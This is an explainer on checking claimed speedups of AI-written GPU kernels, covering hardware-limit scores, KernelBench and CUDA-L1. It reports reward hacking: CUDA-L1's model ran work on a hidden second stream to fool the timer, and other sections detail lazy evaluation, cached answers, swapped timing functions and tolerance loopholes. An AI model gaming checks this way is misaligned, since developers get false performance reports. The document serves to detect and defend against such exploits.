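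The fused limit is often too generous because it assumes unlimited storage on the chip. Real kernels may have to read the same data several times because it does not all fit. On KernelBench's single operations, default PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times as long as the fused limit, but only 1.9 times as long as a limit that accounts for the size of the chip's storage. The stricter limit would catch more false gains, though it requires a more complicated calculation.

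Simply asking a language model for the limit is risky. When Huang and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, it was right on 96 of 100 single operations but on only 19 of KernelBench's 50 Level 3 tasks. Of its 46 wrong answers across all levels, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten.

### From a limit to a score

SOL-ExecBench scores a kernel by comparing its time T_k with the time of a baseline, T_b, and the hardware limit:

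S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)).

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and a very slow one scores close to 0. A kernel that gives wrong results scores 0. The formula for the score simplifies to S = 1/(2 − f), where f is the share of the gap between the baseline and the limit that the kernel closes. In NVIDIA's first results, which used the PyTorch reference as the baseline, the median score was 0.732, so a typical AI-written kernel closed about 63% of the gap.

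A slow baseline inflates this score much less than it inflates a speedup. Suppose the limit is 1 millisecond and a kernel takes 2. Against a baseline of 4 milliseconds, the speedup is 2 and the score is 0.75. Against a badly written baseline of 40 milliseconds, the speedup is 20 and the score is 0.975. No legitimate score can exceed 1. Because a poor baseline still raises the score, NVIDIA plans to use faster, already optimized programs as baselines in later evaluations. The simpler ratio T_k/T_min does not depend on the baseline and is 2 in both cases.

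The score also limits how much a single false result can raise the average. Over 235 tasks, a false speedup of 100 adds about 0.43 to the mean speedup, while a false score of 1 adds at most 0.004 to the mean score. The benchmark flags any kernel whose time is below the limit, and NVIDIA checks both the kernel and the limit.

NVIDIA's measurements also show that speedup is a poor measure of a kernel's quality. Across the benchmark, the correlation between speedup over PyTorch and distance from the hardware limit was only 0.10. Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the hardware required. The 0.98 correlation NVIDIA reports between the score and the share of the gap closed is weak evidence for the score, because the score is a function of that share, S = 1/(2 − f).

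Other benchmarks have adopted similar measures. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) introduces one that calculates a limit for each real-world task and gives more weight to important tasks.

### Honest kernels that beat the limit

A time below the calculated limit does not prove cheating, because the limit may be based on a wasteful algorithm. If SOLAR analyzed the KernelBench task that multiplies by a diagonal matrix, it would count all the multiplications by zero, which a good kernel skips. SOLAR uses only the shapes of the data, not the values, so it cannot detect this kind of shortcut. For the same reason, if the result of a long calculation is always zero, SOLAR would base the limit on the whole calculation, even though a kernel that just writes zeros gives the right answer.

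The order of operations can also change the minimum time. When a program multiplies four matrices in a row, it can group them in five ways, all of which give the same result apart from rounding. Huang and colleagues examined such a chain from a DeepSeek language model. Working from left to right took 2.04 times as many operations as the best order, so a kernel that used the best order could take about half the minimum time calculated for a left-to-right reference. The count of 2 × 4,096³ in the matrix example also applies only to the ordinary method of multiplication. Strassen's algorithm of 1969 replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, which saves up to an eighth of the arithmetic each time it is applied.

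Cached data can also make a legitimate kernel appear to beat the hardware limit. If a harness times a kernel repeatedly on the same inputs, those inputs may stay in the L2 cache, a small, fast store on the chip. Guo and colleagues put the H100's L2 bandwidth at about 5 to 10 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for main memory. Moving 20 megabytes to or from main memory takes at least 6 microseconds, but it might take only 2 to 4 if all the data is in the cache. SOL-ExecBench avoids this by overwriting the cache before every timed run. It also holds the chip's clock speed constant, because a kernel can beat the calculated limit if the chip runs faster than the speed used in the calculation.

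### False gains that stay within the limit

The check catches only impossible speeds, so it misses the many exploits that stay within the hardware's limits. Hari and colleagues flagged every kernel whose time was more than 10% below the FP16 limit, a margin that allows for measurement noise. The check rarely flagged anything. On their 59 KernelBench tasks, the limit permitted an average speedup of 7.46 over PyTorch, so there was plenty of room for false gains. For GPT-5.2 in one configuration, the average speedup was 2.85 after a review removed the exploits. Without the review, it would have been 5.34, which is still below the average limit.

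The check is weakest where the baseline is much slower than the limit. According to Huang and colleagues, default PyTorch takes on average about 22 times as long as the fused limit on KernelBench's Level 2 tasks and about 55 times as long on Level 3. A false 20-fold speedup on a typical Level 3 task would easily pass the check.

Very small tasks have a similar problem. Launching any kernel takes a few microseconds, and the original ReLU task took only 13 microseconds. Much of that may have been launch time, which the formula ignores, so the limit was far below any time a real kernel could achieve. The Stanford lab later enlarged the task until it took about 7 milliseconds. At that size, a kernel that skips most of the work is much more likely to fall below the limit.

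### When a result is suspiciously close

A time slightly above the limit can be a warning too. The Stanford lab's formula assumes perfect use of the chip, no launch time and no repeated reads. Good kernels normally take longer, so the lab recommends looking more closely at any result that almost exactly matches the limit.

How close to the hardware's peak a credible result can come depends on the operation. For large memory-bound operations, 90% of the peak is credible, as the softmax kernel shows, although reaching it took specialists and careful use of several levels of memory. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) describes a matrix-multiplication kernel that reached 95% of the peak at its best size but did much worse across the 32,768 combinations of dimensions tested. A result of 95% is therefore possible for one well-chosen size but would be surprising for every size.

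A sensible rule is to read the code of any AI-written kernel that reaches more than about 90% of the limit, and to have someone else time it before announcing the result. For a complete neural network, a much lower percentage should prompt the same checks, because the fused limit assumes that almost no intermediate results leave the chip, and real kernels for whole networks rarely come close to that.

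## Checking that the clock measured all the work

Comparing a kernel's speed with the hardware limit exposes only impossible speeds. To check a speed that is physically possible, a reviewer has to look at how the harness measured the time, because a kernel can do all of its work but do most of it while the clock isn't running. In 2025 this happened with a third of the programs from one system, CUDA-L1. Its developers announced an average speedup of 17.7x, which they corrected to 3.12x.

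### How a GPU timer works

The CPU continues running its own code as soon as it has launched a kernel, so a CPU timer is accurate only if it stops after the GPU has finished. If the launch takes 5 microseconds and the kernel then runs for 5 milliseconds, a timer that stops right after the launch shows about a thousandth of the true time.

Most harnesses, like KernelBench's, instead let the GPU record the time at two markers, called events, in its queue. The CPU reads the difference once the GPU has finished.

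This works because a stream is a queue. Hugging Face's *Unlocking asynchronicity in continuous batching* explains that the GPU operations in a stream, such as kernel launches and memory copies, run in the order the program submitted them. The end event therefore can't complete before the kernels ahead of it in the same stream. However, a program may create more streams, and operations in different streams may run at the same time, according to the documentation of Warp, a Python library for GPU programming. An event marks a point in its own stream and normally doesn't wait for work in the others.

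### CUDA-L1 and the second stream

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to speed up the 250 KernelBench tasks. Each prompt gives the model two earlier programs with their speedups and instructs it to work out why one is faster before writing a new one. The new program's speedup is the reward in reinforcement learning and also determines how likely the program is to appear as an example in later prompts.

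An exploit could therefore spread in two ways. To choose examples, the system sorts its earlier programs into groups with similar scores and draws a group with probability

P(group i) ∝ exp((sᵢ − μ)/τ),

where sᵢ is the group's average score, μ is the mean of all the group averages, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the draw favors high scores. Li and colleagues write that subtracting μ keeps very large scores from dominating. It can't do that, since μ is the same for every group and cancels out. With τ = 10, for example, a group with a score of 50 would be about 130 times as likely to come up as one with a score of 1.5.

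The first version of the paper, from July 2025, reported a mean speedup of 17.7 and a peak of 449. The system had found a way around KernelBench's timer, which works as follows:

1. The harness records the start event in the main stream.
2. The candidate creates a second stream and launches its computation there.
3. The main stream is now empty, so when the harness records the end event, the GPU reaches it almost immediately.
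4. The harness waits for all GPU work to finish, including the work in the second stream.
5. The harness reads the time between the two events, which is a few microseconds however long the computation took.

The wait in step 4 makes the exploit hard to notice. The harness waits for the whole computation, so the output is complete and correct by the time anyone looks at it. The only mistake is that the wait comes after the end event instead of before it.

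Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) in their initial implementation used this loophole, producing an overall 18-fold speedup. If the other 168 programs averaged a 3-fold speedup, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50-fold. The team's web page, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1*, calls the 18-fold speedups "entirely fake".

### Who caught it, and what remained

The current version of the paper, the thirteenth, dates from November 2026. It doesn't mention 17.7 or state that the first headline number came from the stream bug. But 17.7 rounds to 18, and both numbers describe the same system on the same 250 tasks, so they are almost certainly the same result.

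Li and colleagues list the stream exploit among the behaviors they identified during initial training. That account must be incomplete, because a team that already understood the bug would hardly have published the number the bug produced. In a discussion on the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1*, an outside user reported retesting five of the tasks with corrected benchmarking and finding that all five speedups were below 1.5. The developers replied that they had updated their code to address the user's concerns, and they listed a fix to the "time synchronization issue" among the changes. Outside criticism seems likely to have prompted at least part of the correction.

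Five tasks are a small sample, but the user's result agrees well with the corrected paper, where the median speedup over default PyTorch is 1.42. A quarter of the tasks have a speedup of 1.17 or less. The mean is 3.12, but a few tasks still raise it considerably. The ten largest speedups range from 10.5 to 120.3, and the mean of the other 240 is about 1.9.

Some of those ten come from shortcuts that no timer could detect. Multiplication by a diagonal matrix, where a kernel can legitimately skip the zeros, ranks second with a speedup of 64. Another task, with a speedup of 14.5, takes a mean and then applies softmax, the combination that let one of Sakana's kernels skip a convolution. The largest speedup also depends heavily on the hardware. When Li and colleagues ran the same programs on five GPU models, it ranged from 64 to 368, while the median stayed between 1.18 and 1.42.

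### Repairing the stream timer

An obvious symptom of the stream exploit is a large gap between the times measured by the CPU's clock and by the GPU events. If the CPU's clock starts before the launch and stops after a wait for all GPU work, it will show 5 milliseconds where the events show a few microseconds. A small gap is normal because the CPU's time includes the launch, but a factor of 100 is not normal on a task of this length. Another symptom is a running time that stays the same when the input becomes ten times larger.

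Li and colleagues repaired the harness so that it records the end event only after the main stream has waited for every stream the candidate created. They add that changing the prompt was not enough. The repair requires a complete list of the candidate's streams, but a program could create a stream inside compiled CUDA code, where a harness written in Python may not detect it.

Waiting for the whole GPU doesn't require a list of streams. The harness waits until every stream is empty, records the start event, runs the candidate, waits for every stream again, and then records the end event. The second wait adds microseconds to each measurement because the CPU has to detect that the GPU has finished before it can submit the end event. This hardly matters for a task that takes several milliseconds.

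Extra streams have a legitimate use, so banning them would be simpler but would also rule out some real speedups. If a neural network splits into two branches that don't depend on each other, a program can run them side by side and finish sooner. A timer that waits for both branches measures the time saved correctly. In its February 2025 study, METR dropped 17 solutions that used streams because it couldn't measure their speed reliably. It also removed one result that was far too fast, which it traced to the reuse of the reference's memory. So both the stream problem and the flaw behind Sakana's false speedups were on record before either company announced its results.

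Other developers have since adopted DeepReinforce's defenses. Wafer uses a checking module that it adapted largely from CUDA-L2, DeepReinforce's follow-up project. To detect hidden streams, the module runs a kernel several times and compares the ratios between the timings. It used to discard the outputs of those extra runs. Wafer added a check that the outputs match exactly after finding a kernel that failed silently on AMD's GPU software, giving different outputs for identical inputs. The check adds little computation because the runs have to happen anyway, but it will also reject some correct kernels, since rounding can vary between runs when thousands of threads add to one total in whatever order they finish.

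### Results computed after the clock stops

Waiting for every stream doesn't help if the candidate hasn't started the work. In the lazy-evaluation exploit, the candidate returns an object that resembles a tensor (PyTorch's type for arrays of numbers) but contains only the inputs and instructions for the computation. The GPU has nothing to do, so the harness finds it idle and stops the clock. The computation runs later, when the correctness test reads the object's numbers to compare them with the reference output. The numbers are right, so the test passes.

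PyTorch makes this easy because it lets programmers define their own variants of a tensor and decide what happens when other code uses one. These variants have many legitimate uses, and a harness that checks only whether the output is a tensor will accept them.

Here both clocks show a time close to zero, so comparing them doesn't expose the problem. The missing time is added to the correctness test, which takes longer than comparing two finished arrays should. For a 5-millisecond kernel, nobody would notice the extra time without measuring it.

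The harness can accept only PyTorch's standard tensor type, rejecting every variant of it, and should also check that the output has its own GPU memory. A more general repair is to use the output before stopping the clock, for instance by copying all of it to another buffer. This forces the computation to happen while the clock is running, however the candidate tries to postpone it. The copy also adds the same amount of time to the baseline and the candidate, which pulls a real speedup toward 1. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds, the candidate 1 and the copy 0.5, the measured speedup is 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7 instead of 2. The harness can time the copy separately and subtract that time from both measurements.

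### Answers saved from an earlier run

A harness usually times many runs on the same inputs, so a candidate can compute the answer once and return the saved copy in later runs. KernelBench does three warm-up runs before its 100 timed runs, so such a candidate would do the real computation during the warm-up, which isn't timed.

The programs that CUDA-L1 wrote saved outputs in a table, indexed by the memory address of the input. If an input arrived at an address already in the table, the program returned the saved output without reading the input's values. Li and colleagues point out that this should fail the correctness test, because new values at the same address need a new output. In a few cases the saved output passed anyway, because it was within the test's tolerance of the correct one. This can happen on tasks whose output hardly changes with the input.

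The exploit can also pass without relying on the tolerance. If each new test input is stored at a new address, the program has no saved answer for that address, so it computes the answer properly and passes. During the timed runs, the address stays the same and the program returns saved answers. Whether this happens depends on how the harness allocates memory, which few people would think to check.

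The harness should record the time of each run separately, starting with the first, to detect a kernel that saves its answer and reuses it. A kernel that takes 5 milliseconds on the first run and 10 microseconds on every later run is probably not computing anything after the first. An average over the timed runs hides this pattern because the slow run happened before timing began.

Using fresh inputs for every timed run prevents most caching. The best way to do this is to write new numbers into the same memory between runs, outside the timed interval, and compare the output of a timed run with the reference. A program that caches results only by memory address will then return an outdated answer and fail the comparison. Allocating new memory for each input is a weaker defense, because the program may do the full computation during the test and return a cached result only when an address is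 reused.

### Replaced timing functions

A candidate can also change the clock itself, because many harnesses run the candidate's Python code in their own process, where it can replace functions in the libraries they share. It could replace PyTorch's function for waiting on the GPU with one that returns immediately, so that a CPU timer stops after the launch without waiting for the GPU to finish. Or it could replace the function that reads the time between two events with one that always returns a tiny number.

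Altering the timing function inflates a candidate's speedup when the harness timed the baseline earlier or reads its time from a file. Both arrangements are common because they save work when a search tests hundreds of candidates against one baseline. If the harness instead times the baseline afterward with the same altered function, the baseline looks just as fast and the speedup comes out near 1. Timing the baseline again after the candidate is therefore a useful check. If the baseline's time has suddenly dropped, the candidate has probably changed something that the two measurements share.

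A harness can save its own copies of the timing functions before it loads the candidate, use only those copies, and check afterward that the candidate hasn't replaced the originals. This stops simple attempts, but code in the same process can still alter the harness's variables or its other functions. A clock in a separate process, which the candidate can't reach, gives much better protection. Its measurements include some extra overhead, but they only have to be accurate enough to show that a run reported as 0.01 milliseconds really took 5 milliseconds.

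### CUDA-L1's other defenses

To measure speedups accurately, Li and colleagues reserved a whole GPU for each evaluation, because timings varied more on a shared one even when it seemed nearly idle. They ran both the reference and the candidate in every round, in random order, and repeated this for 30 minutes per candidate, which gave tens of thousands to a million rounds. They then divided the measured speedups into seven groups, averaged each group, and discarded the evaluation if the variance between the averages exceeded 0.005. The final score was the median of the seven averages. If a speedup was above 3, or more than twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accepted the speedup only if the two results differed by less than 10%.

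These steps deal well with random noise, but they would not expose the stream exploit. A false 50x speedup looks the same in every round and in either order, and it reappears on the second GPU because the same faulty harness is measuring it. A repeat measurement can reveal a systematic error only if it uses a different method, such as the CPU's clock or somebody else's code.

The paper's remaining defenses target exploits directly. When a reward rose sharply, a second model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the code for exploits. Its prompt included the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. DeepSeek-R1 caught more than 60% of exploits, which is useful but not enough for a search loop, where a single missed exploit can produce a false gain. If each exploit independently has a 60% chance of being caught, the probability that at least one of three escapes is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

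Li and colleagues also limited how much the model could gain from any single result:

r_smooth = clip((r − μ)/σ, −1.5, 1.5),

where r is the reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They justify the limit of 1.5 by arguing that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant. This confuses two quantities, because the formula limits the number of standard deviations, not the speedup. It still weakens the pull of an exploit. Take eight programs, seven with an honest speedup of 1.2 and one with a false speedup of 100. The exploit is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula cuts that to 1.5. The honest programs get −0.4 each. Training would therefore still favor the exploit over all the others, only less strongly.

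The paper also describes an exploit unrelated to the clock. Some programs reduced the batch size or the dimensions of the task so that there was less to compute. The prompt told the model not to change these settings or save earlier results. A harness can enforce the rule on settings by fixing the sizes itself and passing them to both the candidate and the reference.

### Warm-up and cached data

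False gains also arise when no person or AI system has exploited anything. The first run of a GPU program is often much slower than later ones, because the system has to load the code, reserve memory and sometimes compile the program. Suppose the baseline and the candidate each take 1 millisecond per run, and whichever program runs first takes another 200 milliseconds to start up. If the harness measures the baseline first, without a warm-up, the baseline averages 3 milliseconds over 100 runs. The candidate then appears to be three times faster, even if the two programs have identical code.

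In *Unexpected Performance Behavior with CUDA Software Prefetcher, Warm-Up Kernel and GEMV*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a programmer describes a kernel that fetches data in advance for a matrix-vector multiplication. The kernel seemed to make the multiplication faster, but the improvement "essentially disappears" after warm-up runs of both kernels. A likely explanation is that launching the prefetching kernel first completed some start-up work that would otherwise have happened during the timed multiplication. The test also had, by accident, the same layout as the stream exploit. The prefetching kernel ran in its own stream, and the program launched it before recording the start event, so the events around the multiplication didn't directly measure the time prefetching took.

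Data left in the chip's cache can also distort a comparison. If the baseline reads its inputs from main memory and the candidate then reads the same inputs from the cache, the candidate has an unfair advantage. The H100's L2 cache is roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast as its main memory, so a memory-bound kernel could appear that much faster for this reason alone.

Running the two programs in random order, as CUDA-L1 does, spreads the advantage of cached data evenly between them. Both may still run faster than they would in real use, where other kernels have usually filled the cache with other data. SOL-ExecBench overwrites the cache before every timed run, which removes the advantage and gives a more realistic time, provided that the harness also does this for the baseline.

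### Launch overhead on tiny tasks

If a task is very small, the clock mostly measures the time it takes to launch kernels. One KernelBench task in the CUDA-L1 paper applies softmax to 16 rows of 16,384 numbers, about a megabyte of data. An H100 could read that much and write it back in about 0.6 microseconds, while a launch takes several microseconds.

For a single operation, launch overhead can hide real differences. If launching takes 5 microseconds and two kernels run for 1 and 2 microseconds, the measured times are 6 and 7, so the kernel that runs twice as fast shows a speedup of only 1.17. For a sequence of operations, the overhead can make a modest improvement look large. Five operations that each take 5 microseconds to launch and 1 microsecond to run need 30 microseconds in total. A fused kernel that does the same work with one launch needs 10, a speedup of 3. If each operation runs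 for 1 millisecond instead, the times are 5.025 and 5.005 milliseconds, and the speedup falls to 1.004. At that size, the saving from fewer launches is negligible, though fusing may still help by reducing memory traffic.

In CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues also compared their programs with a baseline that uses CUDA Graphs, which records a series of kernel launches and replays them with very little CPU work. Claude 4 wrote the CUDA Graphs versions, and 229 of the 250 worked.

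| | Level 1 (single operations) | Level 2 (sequences) | Level 3 (whole networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over default PyTorch | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| Median speedup over CUDA Graphs | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Tasks more than 1% faster than default PyTorch | 80 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 48 of 50 |
| Tasks more than 1% faster than CUDA Graphs | 68 of 88 | 53 of 94 | 26 of 47 |

The median gain didn't fall on single operations, where there are few launches to save, but most of the typical gain disappeared on sequences and whole networks. Much of what the model had learned on those longer tasks was probably how to avoid overhead. That helps anyone who runs small tasks, but an existing feature provides the same saving.

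The researcher Tri Dao pointed out that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks in KernelBench finished within microseconds on an H100. In v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged those tasks and shrank the ones that took more than 15 milliseconds, aiming for running times between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

| Task | Original time (ms) | New time (ms) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 | 3.81 | 11 times |
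| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 | 8.47 | 81 times |
| ReLU | 0.013 | 6.97 | about 530 times |
| Sum of values | 0.0148 | 5.41 | about 365 times |

If a launch takes 5 microseconds, it accounts for more than a third of the original ReLU time and less than 0.1% of the new one. The upper limit of 15 milliseconds keeps the benchmark quick enough for a search loop that times thousands of candidates. Because of the change, speedups from the original KernelBench and from v0.1 are not comparable, even on tasks with the same name, so anyone who reports a result needs to give the version or the input sizes.

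## Checking that the output was really computed

An accurate timing means little if the kernel didn't do the computation. A match with the reference output shows only that the two outputs were close for the inputs and runs tested. The kernel could still return wrong results for other inputs, and it may not have computed its output at all. In Sakana's harness, for example, a leftover answer in GPU memory could pass.

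### A tolerance that accepts zeros

Most harnesses use PyTorch's comparison function, which accepts an output if every number in it satisfies

|candidate − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|.

Here a is the absolute tolerance and r is the relative tolerance. The relative part allows for the larger rounding errors of larger numbers. It allows almost no error near zero, so the rule adds the absolute part, which creates a loophole. If a is 0.01 and every correct output is within 0.01 of zero, a program that returns all zeros passes whatever the value of r.

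Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found a real example in KernelBench v0.1, where the tolerance for FP32 is 0.0001. The softmax task there has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides the result by the row's total. Each of these exponentials lies between 1 and e, so the total is at least 393,216 and no output can exceed

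e / 393,216 ≈ 0.000007.

That is about a fourteenth of the tolerance, so a kernel that fills the output with zeros passes. Three other broken kernels passed. One left half of the output unwritten, one stored every value one place too far right, and one lacked a barrier, the instruction that makes threads wait for each other before they use shared results. On a smaller matrix, where the correct values are larger, the first two were wrong by up to 0.00077 and 0.00065, well above the tolerance.

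The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had enlarged its tasks to make the timing reliable, and longer rows make softmax outputs smaller. With the original 16,384 numbers per row, the average output was 24 times as large, but the tolerance of 0.01 was even looser.

Comparing run times with the hardware limit would catch some of these kernels. A kernel that only writes zeros moves half as much data as a correct one, so a well-written version would finish in little more than half the minimum time for a correct kernel. The kernel that skips half of the output still moves 75% of the data, so it would beat the limit only if it used more than 75% of the chip's peak bandwidth, which many AI-written kernels don't.

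### The cost of a stricter tolerance

A stricter tolerance rejects some correct kernels. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each output is a sum of about a million products. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook kernel that adds the products from left to right, and it failed because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. When they switched to Kahan summation, which corrects for the rounding error in each addition, the difference fell to about 0.03.

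KernelBench normally draws its inputs between 0 and 1, so the products average 0.25 and a million of them add up to about 262,000. At that size, an error of 53.5 is 0.02%, roughly twice what the tolerance allows, and 0.03 is the gap between neighboring FP32 numbers. The paper instead describes these outputs as "of order one", which would make 53.5 an absurdly large error.

Developers set very different tolerances. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses, whose tolerances for FP32 ranged from 0.01 to 0.00001. Each harness rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the researchers' own, more thorough audit.

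A tolerance derived from the computation is better. Li, Song and colleagues run the reference in both FP32 and FP64, a more precise eight-byte format, and measure the difference between the two outputs. They allow the candidate an error of about four times the 99th percentile of that difference, with a small minimum. On the softmax task, the minimum absolute tolerance of 0.00000001 would almost certainly apply. The average correct output is about 250 times that tolerance, so the all-zeros kernel would fail.

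Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, instead calculate the tolerance from theory. For a sum of N numbers they allow an error of about

4 × ε × √N × scale,

where ε is the relative precision of the number format and scale reflects the size of the values. The formula has √N and not N because rounding errors in different directions partly cancel. For 131,072 numbers in FP32, it allows about 0.017% of the scale, some 60 times less than a tolerance of 1%.

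### Inputs that let special cases through

No tolerance helps if the test inputs never reach the faulty case. The ReLU kernel that just returned its input passed because the test used only positive numbers, which ReLU leaves unchanged. To catch such kernels, Zhang and colleagues tested each one on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01, and −1. On 35 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models they tested had written a kernel that passed on the original inputs but failed on another version. More of these kernels failed on the inputs multiplied by −1 than on either of the other two versions.

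Some of these failures were ordinary mistakes. In one task, GPT-5.5's kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is fast because it needs only one pass over the data, but it may subtract two nearly equal numbers. FP32 keeps about seven significant digits, so if the two numbers are 10,000.01 and 10,000.00, rounding can change their difference by about 10%. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3 and 0.089 when they were divided by 100.

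Varying the input values doesn't reveal a kernel that fails at other shapes. KernelBench allows such kernels, but if developers offer a kernel as a general replacement, the test has to vary the shapes too.

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The test set had 24 small programs, 15 of them correct and nine with a planted error of a kind that language models make. Each program got 30 random tests in each of two number formats, with a mix of regular input sizes and awkward ones such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. Sarkar computed the reference in FP64 and set the tolerance separately for each operation and format. All nine faulty programs had passed a conventional test with one fixed input shape, but fuzzing caught all nine and rejected none of the correct ones. The verdicts on these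 24 programs and two more were the same on five GPU models.

One of the planted errors shows why awkward sizes matter. A GPU kernel often loads a row in a block whose length is a power of two and fills the unused places with a padding value. For softmax, the padding must be minus infinity, because e to that power is zero and adds nothing to the total. The faulty kernel used 0, and e⁰ is 1. Take a row of three zeros, where each output should be 1/3. The kernel pads the row to four places, gets a total of 4 and returns 1/4. A row of length 256 needs no padding, so the error does not appear. The kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes but failed six of ten with awkward ones.

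The study is less convincing about errors that affect every shape. One faulty program omits the factor of ½ in GELU, a common activation function, so all its outputs are twice the correct values. It can pass a tolerance test only if the correct outputs are nearly zero. For an input of 1, GELU gives about 0.84 and this program gives about 1.68, which KernelBench's test would reject even at its original tolerance. The conventional test in the study must have been much weaker than KernelBench's. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence that the method rarely rejects correct kernels, because a method that wrongly rejects one in ten would still accept all 15 in the study about 21% of the time. According to Shah and Shrestha, a follow-up by Sarkar with stricter, fitted tolerances raised the detection rate from 73% to 82% but wrongly rejected 20 of 1,882 correct cases, up from none.

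Shah and Shrestha ran ten checks on 2,638 AI-generated kernels that another system had already accepted and timed. They report that 39.5% failed at least one check that involves no numerical tolerance. Most of these failures came from one check, which places infinities and NaN (the code for an undefined result) in the input and requires the output to have them in the same places as the reference. Without that check, the figure is 8.7%. A kernel that hides a NaN can do harm in training, where a NaN is a sign that something has gone wrong. But its speedup may well be genuine, so 8.7% is the more useful figure for judging speed claims.

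Li, Song and colleagues found wrong outputs in 25 of 241 programs (10%) from CUDA-L1 and in 35 of 229 (15%) from the AI CUDA Engineer. Their tests still missed two of 12 deliberately faulty kernels. One returned an outdated cached answer, and the other was correct only for certain shapes.

### Lower precision inside the tolerance

A kernel can also become faster by computing less accurately. FP32 stores 23 bits of each number's fraction. Tensor cores in TF32 mode round the inputs to 10 bits before multiplying them, and BF16 keeps 7. The rounding error per number is at most about 0.05% for TF32 and 0.4% for BF16, so the product of two BF16 numbers is off by less than 0.8%. If all the inputs are positive, the relative error of a sum can't exceed that of its worst product, so a BF16 multiplication with an accurate running total will always pass a relative tolerance of 1%. The change of format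 alone can make a kernel up to 15 times faster on an H100 than a baseline that stays in FP32.

A model can downgrade precision without intending to. Triton, a popular language for GPU kernels, uses TF32 by default when a kernel multiplies FP32 matrices on recent NVIDIA chips. Martínez and Sorensen examined five generated kernels that relied on this default. Each kernel needed a tolerance between 0.00073 and 0.00092 to pass, so all five failed at 0.0001 and passed at 0.001. After a one-word change that forces full FP32, all five passed at 0.0001 but ran significantly slower.

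A kernel's running total needs more precision than its inputs. FP16 can't represent 2,049, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones in FP16, one at a time, stops at 2,048. Shah and Shrestha therefore check separately whether a kernel with FP16 inputs keeps its total in FP32. A test with short sums may not reveal the difference.

### When lower precision is fair

Many AI models already run in BF16, and choosing a lower-precision format that is accurate enough is a legitimate optimization. The speed comparison becomes misleading when the baseline has to use a higher-precision format. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow TF32 in the baseline and set the tolerance at 0.001, which lets candidates use it too. When they used BF16 for both the baseline and the candidates, GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 2 rose to 1.63, compared with 0.85 when the baseline used TF32.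 They attribute this to fusion, which matters more when multiplication takes less time. Speedups in BF16 can therefore be real, but correct solutions are harder to produce. The model solved 84.5% of these tasks, down from 99%.

Whether a small error is acceptable also depends on which model the kernel will run in. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, installed 1,160 published kernels from CUDA-L1 and the KernelBench leaderboard in 13 real models. In 55% of 2,739 trials, the replacement changed at least one of the model's outputs. Accuracy usually changed little, but in 11 trials it fell by more than 50%. In the worst case, Gemma-4-E4B's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU dropped from 67.0% to 5.5%. Random guessing among four answers would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable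 answers.

Wang and colleagues also added errors of the same size to different parts of a model. The errors changed the output for 73.6% of inputs when added to one normalization layer, and for none when added to the final layer. A single tolerance for all kernels can't account for such differences. Someone who claims a speedup from lower precision should state the number formats of the inputs and the running total, allow the baseline the same lower precision, and measure the accuracy of a model that uses the kernel.

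### Wafer's 104-fold speedup

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a GPU kernel written by the company's own AI agent. The kernel combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which randomly zeroes some values during training) and softmax for AMD's MI300X chip. The harness recorded a speedup of 104.89x and a running time of 0.020 milliseconds.

The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of the chip's shared memory, 256 more than the hardware has. Two small arrays for intermediate softmax results pushed it over the limit. According to Wafer, the version of AMD's software in use allowed this without an error, and the kernel read and wrote stray memory. The output passed for the same reason as the all-zeros kernel's, which is that the tolerance of 0.001 was much larger than the average correct value. Each row has 16,384 outputs that should add up to 1, so they average about 0.00006.

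Wafer's engineers noticed because the number looked wrong. A routine comparison with the hardware limit would have revealed the problem too. The weight matrix alone has 16,384² numbers of four bytes each, or 1.07 gigabytes. Reading it in 0.020 milliseconds would require about 54 terabytes per second, nearly seven times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200.

The kernel passed again when Wafer retested it with its existing defenses. It crashed immediately under a newer version of AMD's software, because that version rejects oversized memory requests. Wafer then added a check that repeated runs on the same inputs give bit-for-bit identical outputs. The kernel fails this check even under the older software, because the stray memory changes between runs.

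The published explanation doesn't account for the speed. In the code that Wafer printed, the kernel does the entire matrix multiplication before it uses the two small arrays, so stray memory in those arrays would ruin the results without saving any time. Perhaps the kernel never ran and the harness read an output buffer that nothing had filled, which would explain both the garbage results and the 0.020-millisecond time. This is a guess, since Wafer is the only source for the case.

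### What repeated runs miss

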